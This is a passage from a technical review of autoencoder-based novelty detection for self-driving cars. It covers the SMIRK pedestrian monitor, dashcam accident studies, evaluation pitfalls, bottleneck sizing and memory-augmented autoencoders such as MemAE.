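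At first they gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall and heavy fog, but the errors for pedestrians and simple shapes were too similar to tell the two apart, because the background affected the errors more than the object did. They then cropped the image to the detected object and stretched the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian, which worked best of the three ways of cropping they tried. The autoencoder's code had 1,024 numbers, about 3 per cent of the size of the input.

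The internal test had 105,588 images with objects up to 80 metres away. The detection network alone made 444 false detections, most of them cones and spheres. The autoencoder reduced these to 13 by rejecting all the shapes. The remaining 13 were real pedestrians whose position the network had marked inaccurately. Engineers who had not taken part in the development then ran a separate verification on new images. False detections fell from 330 to 23, and the autoencoder again rejected all the shapes.

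These shapes were easy to flag. A plain cone looks little like a person in clothes, and Borg and colleagues say that the simulated scenes hardly varied apart from moving clouds. The autoencoder also received only objects that the detection network had mistaken for pedestrians. We can therefore learn little from this result about real objects with familiar parts, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

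The autoencoder also wrongly rejected pedestrians far more often in the verification than in the internal test. In the internal test it rejected 20 of 101,320 correctly detected pedestrians. In the verification it rejected 2,762 of 151,976, or 1.8 per cent, about 90 times the rate. All the rejected pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car. Men accounted for 2,546 of the rejections, children for 203 and women for 13, although the three groups had almost equal numbers of images. One or a few of the male figures must have looked unfamiliar to the autoencoder. SMIRK still met its formal requirements. But in this design a false alarm makes the car ignore a person, and an object that SMIRK has rejected once stays rejected.

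The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, where it could not separate cylinders from pedestrians, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. If they are right, nearby pedestrians were also unfamiliar to the autoencoder, and their errors were as high as those of the cylinders. This seems to be the opposite of unwanted reconstruction, but the monitor still cannot tell cylinders from pedestrians.

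### Accidents on truck dashcams

Haresh, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Dashcam Videos*, trained an autoencoder on 254 ordinary truck videos from YouTube. They tested it on 56 videos that contained a collision, a near miss, a rollover or a truck leaving the road. They fed the network 32-frame clips and checked whether its score could be used to identify the frames in which the accident happened.

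The test compared two sizes of code, one a twelfth of the size of the clip and the other two thirds.

| Size of code, relative to the clip | Reconstruction error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 0.344 | 0.712 |
| Two thirds | 0.244 | 0.637 |

The larger code gave visibly better pictures but worse detection. In the highway experiment, too, better reconstruction of normal road did not improve detection. Engineers training an autoencoder usually pick the network with the lowest error on normal data, and here they would have picked the worse monitor.

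But most of the accidents in the videos involve ordinary vehicles in a dangerous arrangement, so the videos don't directly test unfamiliar objects. A network can reconstruct two colliding cars accurately because it has learned what cars look like. In one video, the score was higher when the truck's wiper passed in front of the camera than when a car hit the truck. Haresh and colleagues conclude that reconstruction error works well for detecting things that look new but poorly for detecting familiar things in unusual situations.

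They also list results for another plain autoencoder on three sets of videos. Its AUROC was 0.921 on footage from a fixed camera on a university campus, where the novel objects were things like a car on a footpath. It was 0.701 on videos from a more varied set of fixed cameras, and 0.640 on the truck videos. Gong and colleagues' version of this network, which adds a memory of normal patterns, did no better on the truck videos, at 0.636. Results from fixed cameras are a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in a moving vehicle.

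### How a test can flatter a monitor

Habib and colleagues once classified 96.3 per cent of their images correctly with the same network that had missed nearly every novel object. They changed only how they scaled the scores. Before comparing scores with a threshold, they had converted them to a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. This time they scaled the scores of the normal and novel images separately.

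An invented example shows what this does:

| Group | Original scores | Scores scaled within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.030 | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 1 |
| Novel | 0.002, 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 | 0, 0.80, 0.90, 1 |

Three of the four scores are the same in both groups, so the original scores cannot tell the groups apart. After scaling, a threshold of 0.5 sorts six of the eight images correctly, because one high score among the normal images has pushed the others towards 0 and one low score among the novel images has pushed the others towards 1. A car could never use this method, because scaling a score requires knowing beforehand whether the image is novel. Habib and colleagues did not base their conclusion on the 96.3 per cent, and they judged that GANomaly had failed on driving scenes.

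A milder version of the problem affects the dashcam study. Haresh and colleagues scaled the scores within each video, which requires no labels but requires the whole video, including the part after the accident. Every test video also contained an accident. The reported AUROC therefore measures how well the monitor finds the worst moment in a video known to contain an accident, whereas a monitor on the road has to detect whether anything is wrong.

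Choosing a threshold using test data can also make a monitor look better than it is. Habib and colleagues chose theirs with the help of 98 novel images from the test set, and the monitor still failed. Genilotti and colleagues report F1 scores at whichever threshold gives the best result on the test data, and describe this as typical for the field. A car manufacturer can't do the same, because it has no examples of objects nobody has thought of. SMIRK's developers set their threshold to reject about as many validation images as there were outliers. This also uses knowledge of novel objects, but it is easier to defend because the outliers were cylinders and the later tests used other shapes.

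Many tests take the normal images from one dataset and the novel ones from another. The datasets can differ in camera, weather and country, so a monitor can separate them by scenery without responding to the strange object. *Conditioning Latent-Space Clusters for Real-World Anomaly Classification* (Bogdoll, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2023) used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as normal and took most of its anomalous images from other collections, one of which consists of road pictures from the internet. Its variational autoencoder trained on examples of both groups and classified images by their codes. It identified 97 to 100 per cent of the anomalous images but also flagged 32 to 43 per cent of the normal ones. The paper reports that it also found small anomalies in images without such a change of scenery.

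The highway experiment has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a thumbnail photograph of a frog differs from a patch of asphalt in almost every respect. An easy precaution would be to score the same test images with a crude measure, such as contrast. If contrast alone gives an AUROC near 0.875, the test reveals very little about what the autoencoder has learned.

Pasting novel objects into ordinary road images keeps the scenery the same but can introduce other clues. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise an existing benchmark because its pasted objects have unnatural edges and light from the wrong direction. They placed their own simulated objects in the scene before rendering it, so that the lighting matched.

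A method may correctly flag a frame for reasons that have little to do with the unfamiliar object. In the comparison by Genilotti and colleagues, a method called PatchCore separated frames with and without anomalies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But its maps of the anomalies' locations were among the worst, with a pixel-level average precision between 0.02 and 0.09, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the best methods. A frame-level score alone would have hidden how poorly PatchCore located the anomalies. The test images came from only ten simulated scenes.

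Scores also depend on which part of the image is tested. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) describes a test on *Lost and Found*, a dataset of real streets with small items such as toys and cargo lying on the road. The test included an older type of autoencoder, trained specifically to reconstruct road surface. This autoencoder did much better when the test ignored everything outside the road, though the paper's new method still beat it. The new method also scored higher on the road alone, where *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) gives its AUROC as 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the whole scene. Restricting the test is reasonable if the monitor will only watch the road, but the two figures measure different things and aren't directly comparable. Labels can also depend on position, so that a rock in the middle of the road counts as an anomaly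 while the same sort of rock beside the road counts as normal.

### What a better test would measure

A test for unwanted reconstruction should withhold whole classes of object, as Hendrycks and colleagues and Habib and colleagues did, and someone should look at the test images to check that the objects are visible. The test should also keep each drive entirely within either the training set or the test set, as SMIRK's developers did with their video sequences when they divided their development data.

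The most useful measurement is one that none of these studies reports: the error inside the outline of the novel object, compared with the error on familiar objects of similar size, distance and lighting. The match matters because a plain surface has a low error whether or not it is familiar. Suppose a monitor misses most motorcycles. With invented figures, the comparison could come out in three ways:

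| Error on withheld motorcycles | Error on matching cars | Likely reason for the misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | The network copies motorcycles as well as cars |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | Averaging over the frame hides a clear difference |
| 0.030 | 0.030 | The network draws all vehicles badly |

Each would call for a different repair, and scoring the image in patches would help only in the second case.

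Cars and motorcycles still differ in shape and detail, so a stricter test would compare the autoencoder with a second, otherwise identical one trained with the motorcycles left in. If both reconstruct motorcycles equally well, the error can't show whether motorcycles were in the training images. A simulator allows another matched comparison, because it can render the same street with and without the object. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses a similar idea for software agents that learn by trial and error. It compares scores from after the start of a fault with scores from undisturbed runs at the same time steps, so that ordinary changes during a run don't count as detections. The test environment is a simulated lunar lander, but the method would also apply to driving.

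Testers should record the errors on both kinds of image throughout training. In the highway experiment, the AUROC stayed almost level, which on its own could have meant that the network had stopped learning. Only the two errors show that it was improving on both kinds of image. Tracking them would also show whether detection was better earlier in training, before the network became good at copying everything.

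Withheld classes only cover objects that somebody thought to withhold. Bouman and Heskes, in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, therefore advise users to check at least whether a trained network reconstructs anything well outside the normal data. They searched two-number codes point by point, which would be impossible with a code of 1,024 numbers. Developers would instead have to start from many random codes and adjust each one to find pictures that look abnormal but have a low error. Finding such a picture proves that the monitor has a blind spot, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that no blind spot exists. The search also has to be repeated whenever the network is retrained.

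The final result should be a miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate, with the threshold set on normal images outside the test set. This takes many normal images. With 902 of them, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent depends on the nine highest scores, so a few odd pictures could shift the threshold considerably. Hodge and colleagues say that safety-critical systems need separate data for verification and testers who are independent of the developers. SMIRK supports both recommendations, since its developers' own test found 20 rejected pedestrians and the independent test found 2,762.

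The number of novel objects in a test limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If a monitor misses a share p of all novel objects, the probability that it misses none in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0295. A perfect result in 100 trials is therefore still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true miss rate of about 3 per cent. Rausch and colleagues' autoencoder had this result when it flagged all of a hundred letters. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

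The trials also have to be independent, and video frames of the same object are not. At 30 frames a second, a motorcycle in view for a little over three seconds appears in a hundred images, but these are closer to one trial than to a hundred because the rider, paint and light are the same in all of them.

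## Narrowing the bottleneck

The simplest remedy for unwanted reconstruction is a smaller code. If the code has only enough capacity for ordinary road images, the autoencoder should blur or change an unfamiliar object, and the object's reconstruction error should rise. Designers can limit the code by using fewer numbers, a coarser grid, a sparsity penalty or added noise.

### Ways to limit the code

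Removing numbers from the code has the most predictable effect. A linear network loses one direction for each number removed, starting with the directions in which normal images vary least, so it loses rare or fine detail first.

Designers can also narrow the bottleneck of a convolutional network by shrinking its grid. Each layer that moves its filters two pixels at a time halves the height and width, so five such layers reduce a 96 by 96 pixel picture to a 3 by 3 grid. Each cell then encodes a block of roughly 32 by 32 pixels.

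A sparsity penalty leaves the code wide but pushes most of its numbers to zero for any one image. If y is the code, training minimises

MSE(x, x̂) + λ · Σⱼ |yⱼ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A code of 20 numbers with five active at a time can use any of 15,504 groups of five, so vans and buses can have groups of their own. But the penalty applies only during training. On the road, an unfamiliar object could activate 12 numbers at once, unless the network also has a fixed rule that keeps only the five largest. Yamaç and colleagues added a sparsity penalty to ordinary autoencoders trained on four different sets of digits. It never changed the AUROC by more than 0.007, and in three of the four cases the AUROC fell.

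Variational autoencoders add noise. For each code number, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and during training the decoder receives a random value drawn from that range. Each number also adds a penalty of

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. At that setting the number is pure noise and carries nothing about the image. Sending a precise value requires a small σ, and σ = 0.1 costs about 1.8 even when μ is zero. Training therefore favours precision only where it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it adds in penalty, which fine texture and small objects rarely do. Yamaç and colleagues give this as the reason why their variational autoencoder copied blurred frames better than sharp ones.

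### Local detail in a spatial code

When the code is a grid, its total size says little about how much it lets through. Manakov, Rohm and Tresp (2019), in *Walking the Tightrope*, trained 108 convolutional autoencoders with codes of different shapes. For colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, the input has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 numbers. Three of the code shapes they tried have 1,728 numbers each, a sixteenth of the input:

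| Grid | Numbers per cell | Total | Block of pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 192 | 1,728 | 32 × 32 |
| 6 × 6 | 48 | 1,728 | 16 × 16 |
| 12 × 12 | 12 | 1,728 | 8 × 8 |

Networks with finer grids had much lower errors on new images. Giving each cell more numbers helped only slightly, and not in every case.

A likely reason is that small blocks are simpler and more repetitive than large ones. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so a few numbers can describe most 8-by-8 blocks fairly well by giving the average colour, the direction of shading and the position of an edge. Each training image also contains 144 blocks of that size but only nine 32-by-32 blocks. At the smaller scale, a strap or a wheel rim on a strange vehicle looks like something from the training images, and 12 numbers per cell may be enough to reproduce it.

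Manakov and colleagues recommend smaller grids for detecting outliers, but they didn't test detection. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they measured errors only on new pictures of familiar kinds. A coarse grid raises those errors too. On the most varied of their three collections, everyday photographs, the smallest codes often produced unrecognisable copies, so they may also reproduce ordinary busy streets poorly.

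In *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, Guo (2026) calculates, before training any network, how many numbers each cell needs. The method cuts the training images into blocks and ranks the directions in which the blocks vary by how much variance they account for. It then counts down the ranking until the remaining directions account for no more than a chosen share of the variance, such as 1 per cent. For grey CIFAR-10 thumbnails, each 8-by-8 block needs 32 numbers, so the 16 blocks together need 512, half the number of pixels.

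Munawar and colleagues' highway autoencoder, whose novel inputs were CIFAR-10 images, had a code of the same size. Its code was not a grid, and it learned from road patches, so it may not have used the numbers in its code the way Guo's method would. But the size of the code alone could not prevent it from reconstructing those images.

### Seven numbers for seven digits

Rausch and colleagues tried a much smaller code in their test with seven familiar and three withheld digits. Their original network, with three hidden layers of 50 units each, missed 83 per cent of the withheld digits. When they shrank only the middle layer, to seven units, the network missed fewer, but it still did no better than an ordinary digit classifier that treated digits it was unsure about as novel (14 per cent missed). After they also resized the other layers, to give 512, 128, 7, 128 and 512 units, the network missed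 only 8 per cent.

They propose a rule for the size of the code. If n is the number of normal classes and f the number of units in the code, then

⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ f ≤ n

where the brackets mean rounding up. For seven digits, f lies between 3 and 7. One way to read the lower limit is as the number of yes-or-no answers needed to tell n classes apart, while the upper limit gives each class a unit of its own.

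The network should also have between 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 and 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 layers, including input and output, which is 7 to 9 for seven digits. The layers should narrow quickly towards the code. For a seven-layer network and images of 784 pixels, this means 512 to 1,024 units in the outermost hidden layers and 128 to 512 in the next ones. The best design has the fewest layers, the narrowest outer layers and the largest code that the rules permit.

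The drop from 83 to 8 per cent doesn't measure the effect of code size alone. The reshaped network has about 936,000 weights, compared with 83,000 in the original. It also flagged 8 of 100 familiar digits, although a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors should flag about one. The larger network probably fitted its training images more closely than new ones, which would have made the threshold too low for new images. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1 per cent of familiar digits would have let more of the withheld digits through.

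Rausch and colleagues also found by experiment that this design worked best for this particular task, so it may do less well on other novel images. They say that their rules have not yet been extensively validated and that tests on real traffic images are still to come. Their further improvement compares a classifier's outputs for the image and its copy, and doesn't change the code.

### What counts as a class in a street

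The rule is easy to apply to a cropped image of one traffic sign. With 40 kinds of sign, the code should have between 6 and 40 numbers. For an image of a whole street, it isn't clear what n should be.

If n is the number of object types and there are ten, the rule allows 4 to 10 numbers. That is too few to record even the positions of six cars, since each position takes two coordinates. Alternatively, each street layout could count as a separate class. If the picture has 100 cells and each can contain any of ten things, there are 10¹⁰⁰ layouts. The rule then gives a minimum of 333 numbers and a maximum of 10¹⁰⁰, which is too high to be a useful limit.

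Cropping each object first, as the emergency braking system SMIRK does, avoids the problem of layout. But SMIRK's autoencoder has only one normal class, pedestrians, so the rule would allow at most one number, and it uses 1,024. Pedestrians differ in clothing, pose, distance and lighting, and the number of classes doesn't reflect this variation. Digits vary less, which may be why seven numbers were enough for them.

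### When the code is too small

A code that is too small also loses detail from ordinary roads. Creusot and Munawar (2015), in *Real-time small obstacle detection on highways using compressive RBM road reconstruction*, trained a restricted Boltzmann machine to reproduce the appearance of road surface. This simple network has one layer of hidden units and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They compared each road patch with its reconstruction to find small objects, and evaluated the method on synthetic textures and real highway video with objects on the road. The differences between patch and reconstruction outlined anomalies better than classic image processing did.

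Smooth asphalt suits such a network because the network needs very few numbers to describe it. Munawar later warned, in his paper with Vinayavekhin and De Magistris, that extreme compression can severely damage the reconstruction of normal images unless their appearance is simple. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) make a similar criticism in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*. They explain that the network's limited power is supposed to preserve smooth road and alter obstacles, but that the approach does not handle textured surfaces. Gravel and patched asphalt would be likely sources of error.

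In *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection*, Munawar and Creusot trained a related system on 100,000 samples from pictures of empty roads. When they ran it as an autoencoder, it reproduced lane markings well but not painted writing, which is rarer, so the writing stood out as a false anomaly. The network had 200 hidden units for a patch of 225 pixels, so the rarity of writing probably mattered more than a shortage of units. Using fewer units would tend to make the problem worse, because training favors common patterns.

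Larger errors on normal images can cause false alarms or missed detections, depending on the threshold. Suppose ordinary frames have errors of up to 0.020, and the threshold is set there. After engineers shrink the code, the error on gravel roads rises to 0.035, so every gravel road triggers an alarm. Resetting the threshold to the 99th percentile of the new errors might raise it to 0.035. That would cut false alarms to 1 per cent, but an unfamiliar vehicle with an error of 0.030 would now go undetected.

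Yamaç and colleagues produced an extreme case with a linear network and normal data lying on two lines, which needs a code of two numbers. When they reduced the code to one number, the average error rose from 0.143 to 1.386 on new normal points and from 0.136 to 1.435 on novel points. Both kinds of point now looked unfamiliar, and the AUROC was 0.422, slightly worse than chance.

### Why nine numbers detected more than two

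Yamaç and colleagues also rebuilt Bouman and Heskes's network, which was trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and had a code of two numbers. Widening the code to nine numbers, with the design otherwise unchanged, raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. If the scores for familiar and novel digits follow bell curves of equal width, the share of novel digits detected at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent rises from about 47 to 54 per cent.

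The gain is modest, but it goes against the rule that Rausch and colleagues propose, which allows a code of two or three numbers for three classes. The code of two numbers follows this rule, but the code of nine, three times the maximum, performs better.

The number of familiar classes was a poor predictor of detection performance in other tests of the nine-number code too. The AUROC was 0.829 with four familiar digits, 0.910 with five and 0.704 with seven. Which digits were familiar and which were novel evidently mattered more than how many were familiar. A novel 1 was especially hard to detect, and in the five-digit test 1 was one of the familiar digits.

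Yamaç and colleagues explain the benefit of a larger code by distinguishing the directions that all normal kinds share from those specific to one kind. All vehicles vary in brightness, for example, but only buses vary in the arrangement of a long row of windows. If there are M equally common kinds, only one image in M makes use of a given specific direction. Its variance over the whole training set is therefore σ²_specific / M, where σ²_specific is its variance within its own kind. A linear network with a small code keeps a shared direction first whenever

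σ²_shared > σ²_specific / M

Suppose there are three familiar kinds. Each has one shared direction with a variance of 1 and one specific direction with a variance of 2. Since 1 is greater than 2/3, the network keeps the shared direction first. An unfamiliar fourth kind has the same shared direction and a specific direction of its own, also with a variance of 2. The average squared errors, summed over pixels, are then:

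| Numbers in the code | Error on familiar kinds | Error on the unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | between 0 and 2 |

With a one-number bottleneck, the network loses what distinguishes the familiar kinds from one another and what makes the fourth kind different, so its errors can't be used to separate the fourth kind from the familiar ones. With four numbers, it reproduces every familiar kind perfectly and still fails on the fourth kind. The familiar images don't determine what a fifth number would do, so it might happen to capture the direction needed to reproduce the fourth kind.

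Yamaç and colleagues prove the preference for shared directions only for linear networks, and only when the directions specific to different kinds are at right angles to each other. In that case, the preference grows stronger as the number of kinds increases. On a road with many types of vehicle, a small code could therefore lose the details of each type early and describe only roughly an average vehicle.

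For the digits, this remains a plausible explanation. The comparison covers only two code sizes, so it doesn't show where an even larger code would begin to copy the novel digits. In Haresh and colleagues' dashcam test, the smaller of two codes did better, but even that was a twelfth of the size of a video clip. Both results are compatible with an intermediate best size that would vary with the network and the images.

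### Choosing a size

A designer can use normal images to tell when a code is too small. Yamaç and colleagues give a minimum code size for a linear encoder that has to keep all normal images distinct. It is the largest number of directions of variation that any two types of object need together. Suppose each type of vehicle varies in six directions, two of which are common to all types. Any two types together need 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 directions, so the code needs at least ten numbers whether there are three types or 30. However, the calculation treats the variation within each type as linear, and a nonlinear decoder still has to learn to turn the codes back into the right images.

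The directions in which real images vary aren't known in advance, so a designer has to estimate the minimum bottleneck size. Guo's calculation is quick, and on 13 sets of small grey images it came within one number per cell of what trained networks needed. But the designer still has to decide how much error to accept. With a limit of 1 per cent of the variance, handwritten digits need 608 numbers for 784 pixels, while Rausch and colleagues did well with seven. A monitor evidently doesn't need such accurate copies, and Guo's method doesn't determine how accurate they should be for detecting novelty.

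A designer can also train networks with several code sizes and compare their errors on normal images kept out of training. It would be best to compare the errors separately for each vehicle type, road surface and kind of weather, because a low average can hide large errors on something as rare as painted writing.

Normal images can't show when the code is too large. Suppose road patches vary a lot in brightness and only slightly in a second feature, a pale stripe. If the code leaves out the stripe, the squared error rises by at most 0.04. A pale plank on the road has a much stronger version of the same stripe, so leaving it out would add 1. A thin cable has a pattern that never occurs in normal images and adds 0.02.

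| Numbers in the code | Normal patches | Plank | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (brightness) | 0 to 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| 2 (brightness and stripe) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

With a one-number code, the monitor detects the plank easily, but many cables have errors within the normal range. With two numbers, it detects every cable but copies the plank perfectly and so misses it. The normal patches are the same in both cases, so measuring them can't show which code is better. That depends on whether planks or cables turn up on the road.

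Designers therefore need some examples of novel objects, even if training uses none. They can withhold a few classes from training, such as motorcycles and trains, and fit a network with each code size. They then choose the size that misses the fewest withheld objects at a fixed false-alarm rate. A final test needs different withheld classes, such as loose cargo and animals, because the chosen size may suit only objects that resemble motorcycles and trains.

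## Rebuilding images only from remembered normal patterns

A memory limits which codes can reach the decoder, whereas a narrow code limits how much information reaches it. During training, the network stores codes typical of normal images. It then finds the stored codes most similar to a new image's code and decodes those instead. An unfamiliar vehicle should therefore come out looking like something from the training images, with a large reconstruction error.

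Gong and colleagues called their 2019 version of this design the memory-augmented autoencoder, or MemAE.

### How a stored code replaces the original

The memory holds N items, m₁ to m_N. Each is a list of numbers as long as the code z that the encoder produces. The network first computes the cosine similarity between z and every item:

d(z, mᵢ) = (z · mᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖mᵢ‖)

Here z · mᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. The similarity is 1 if the two codes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A softmax then turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1:

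wᵢ = exp(d(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(d(z, mⱼ))

The next step, hard shrinkage, sets every weight that doesn't exceed a threshold λ to zero. The network divides the surviving weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. With these final weights ŵᵢ, the decoder receives

ẑ = Σᵢ ŵᵢ mᵢ

Suppose the memory holds only three items, the codes of a van, a bus and a tram, and the threshold is 0.35.

| Stored item | Similarity to the new code | Weight after softmax | Final weight |
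|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Tram | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0 |

The decoder receives only the stored van code, without the details that distinguish the new vehicle from that van. It should therefore reconstruct an ordinary van with little error, but draw a van in place of an overturned trailer, producing a large error.

Training adjusts the items together with the encoder and decoder. Over T training images, it minimises

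(1/T) · Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α · E(ŵₜ) ),  where E(ŵ) = −Σᵢ ŵᵢ log ŵᵢ

E is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when a single item has all the weight. In the example it is 1.03 before shrinkage and 0 afterwards. Gong and colleagues set α to 0.0002 in all their experiments. Because each reconstruction can use only a few items, training favours items that are useful for many normal images.

MemAE still applies its threshold when the monitor is running, whereas a sparsity penalty on an ordinary code applies only during training. In one demonstration, a MemAE trained on images of the digit 5 was given a 9 and reconstructed it as a 5 with a similar outline, while a plain autoencoder copied the 9.

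### Which failures the memory prevents

The memory prevents an autoencoder from copying inputs far beyond the normal data. In the two-pixel example, a linear network reconstructed (100, 100) perfectly because its code could grow to 100. Suppose the memory holds the codes 0.8 and 1.2. Every weighted average of these lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the reconstruction of (100, 100) can't go beyond (1.2, 1.2). The mean squared error is therefore at least 98.8², or about 9,761.

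Mixtures of familiar kinds are harder to exclude. Let the stored codes of the van, bus and tram be (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6), and let an unfamiliar vehicle have the code (3, 3, 0). Its similarity is 0.71 to the van, 0.71 to the bus and 0 to the tram, which gives weights of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The threshold of 0.35 removes only the tram. The van and the bus then get half the weight each, and the decoder receives

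½ · (6, 0, 0) + ½ · (0, 6, 0) = (3, 3, 0)

The memory was supposed to replace this code. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that removes the bus also removes the van.

Combining a softmax with cosine similarity causes a further problem in a large memory. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1/e and e, and no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times as large as another. With 2,000 items, a perfect match gets a weight of only 0.14 per cent if all the other similarities are zero, and 0.37 per cent if they are all −1. Without shrinkage, the decoder therefore receives a blend of almost everything in the memory.

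Such a blend can still carry detail. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the items, so training can make them long, and small differences between the weights then change the sum noticeably. Gong and colleagues warn that a complex combination of many items may reconstruct an anomaly well, so they added hard shrinkage.

They found that thresholds between 1/N and 3/N work well, but the number of items kept can vary widely across that range. If most items are unrelated to the new code, the average exponential is close to 1. A threshold of 1/N then keeps every item with a similarity above 0, possibly hundreds of them, while 2/N keeps only those above 0.69. Unless training had given enough of the other items negative similarities, even a perfect match would fail at 3/N, because e is less than 3.

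### What the memory improved in 2019

Gong and colleagues compared MemAE with a plain autoencoder of similar capacity and tested a version with a memory but neither shrinkage nor the entropy term.

| Test | Plain autoencoder | Memory without sparsity | MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
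| CUHK Avenue | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |

All the figures are AUROCs. In the first two tests, one class of image was normal and the other nine were novel. The last three use surveillance videos in which pedestrians are normal, and vehicles and strenuous movements such as fighting are abnormal. ShanghaiTech is the most varied, with 13 scenes and more than 270,000 training frames.

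MemAE beat the plain autoencoder every time, but often only slightly. If the scores for normal and novel frames follow bell curves of equal width, MemAE would detect about 71 per cent of novel frames on UCSD-Ped2 at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, compared with about 62 per cent for the plain autoencoder. On ShanghaiTech, the figures would be 20 and 18 per cent. These estimates are rough, partly because Gong and colleagues, like Haresh and colleagues, scaled the scores within each video.

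On ShanghaiTech, the memory without sparsity did slightly worse than no memory, as one might expect from a blend of 2,000 items. But the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the 0.009 gap could be chance.

On UCSD-Ped2, removing only the shrinkage lowered MemAE's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.932, and removing only the entropy term lowered it to 0.937. A plain autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its code reached 0.929, about the same as the memory without sparsity, so nearly half of MemAE's gain could be had without a memory.

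The memory slowed the network only slightly, adding about 0.0004 seconds to the roughly 0.026 seconds needed for each frame on a 2017 graphics card. The total is still within the 0.033 seconds available per frame when a camera delivers 30 frames a second.

### A strange vehicle built from remembered pieces

A memory item can describe either a whole picture or one small part of it. Gong and colleagues chose small parts for video because whole clips vary so much. Their encoder turns a clip of 16 grey frames into a grid of features, and the model looks up memory items separately for each position in the grid. Four encoder layers each halve the height and width, which leaves one position for every block of 16 by 16 pixels. Each position also includes information from surrounding pixels, so it covers a region about 31 pixels across.

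The memory therefore restricts each piece of the picture separately. If a grid has 100 positions and each uses just one of 2,000 items, the network can still assemble 2,000¹⁰⁰ different grids, or about 10³³⁰. If each item described a whole picture, the network could produce only 2,000 pictures.

A memory trained on traffic could hold all the parts of an overturned trailer. A position that contains a wheel retrieves a stored wheel, even if the wheel is in an unusual place. The memory doesn't restrict how parts are arranged, although the decoder may have trouble joining parts that never appeared side by side in training, which would raise the error somewhat.

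The surveillance tests hardly exposed this weakness. Their training videos showed pedestrians, so the memory had never stored the wheels and metal panels of a car or bicycle on the footpath. A memory trained on road images would already contain most of the parts needed to reconstruct an unfamiliar vehicle.

*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* reports that MemAE works about equally well at different memory sizes once the memory is large enough, but the test used only UCSD-Ped2, where the camera never moves. A memory for street scenes needs items for asphalt, gravel, snow, foliage and many kinds of vehicle, each in sun and shade. With too few items, the network has to reconstruct some normal surfaces from poor matches, which raises the reconstruction error on those surfaces.

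Adding items to the memory lowers reconstruction errors on normal images, but it also gives the autoencoder more ways to reconstruct unfamiliar objects. Ten items form 45 pairs, while 2,000 form almost two million, and any pair whose weights both remain above zero after shrinkage can be blended in a range of proportions. As with the size of an ordinary autoencoder's code, errors on normal images can show that a memory is too small but not that it is too large.

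*Divide-and-Assemble* (2021) divides the feature grid into blocks, rebuilds each block from memory, and treats block size as the main thing to control. Larger blocks leave less freedom to assemble unfamiliar objects, but they make normal images harder to reproduce. According to the paper, earlier memory methods had brought little improvement on complex images such as those in MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products. The method also uses a second score based on learned features, so its good results don't come from block size alone.

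A road monitor could also crop each vehicle first, as SMIRK does with pedestrians, and store codes for whole vehicles. This would prevent the network from attaching a remembered wheel to the wrong part of a remembered body. But the monitor would depend on a detector to find the unfamiliar object, and the memory would need separate items for different viewpoints, distances and lighting.

### Ten items instead of 2,000

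Park, Noh and Ham (2020), in *Learning Memory-guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*, reduced the memory to ten items of 512 numbers. Two extra training terms keep these few items useful. If q is the code at one position, p₁ the nearest item and p₂ the second nearest, the terms are

compactness: ‖q − p₁‖

separateness: max(0, ‖q − p₁‖ − ‖q − p₂‖ + 1)

The compactness term pulls each code towards its nearest item. On its own, it makes all the items alike, and on UCSD-Ped2 it cancelled the small gain from adding a memory. The separateness term keeps the items apart, since it reaches zero only when the nearest item is at least 1 closer to the code than the second nearest. With both terms, the AUROC was 0.902, compared with 0.864 for the same autoencoder without a memory.

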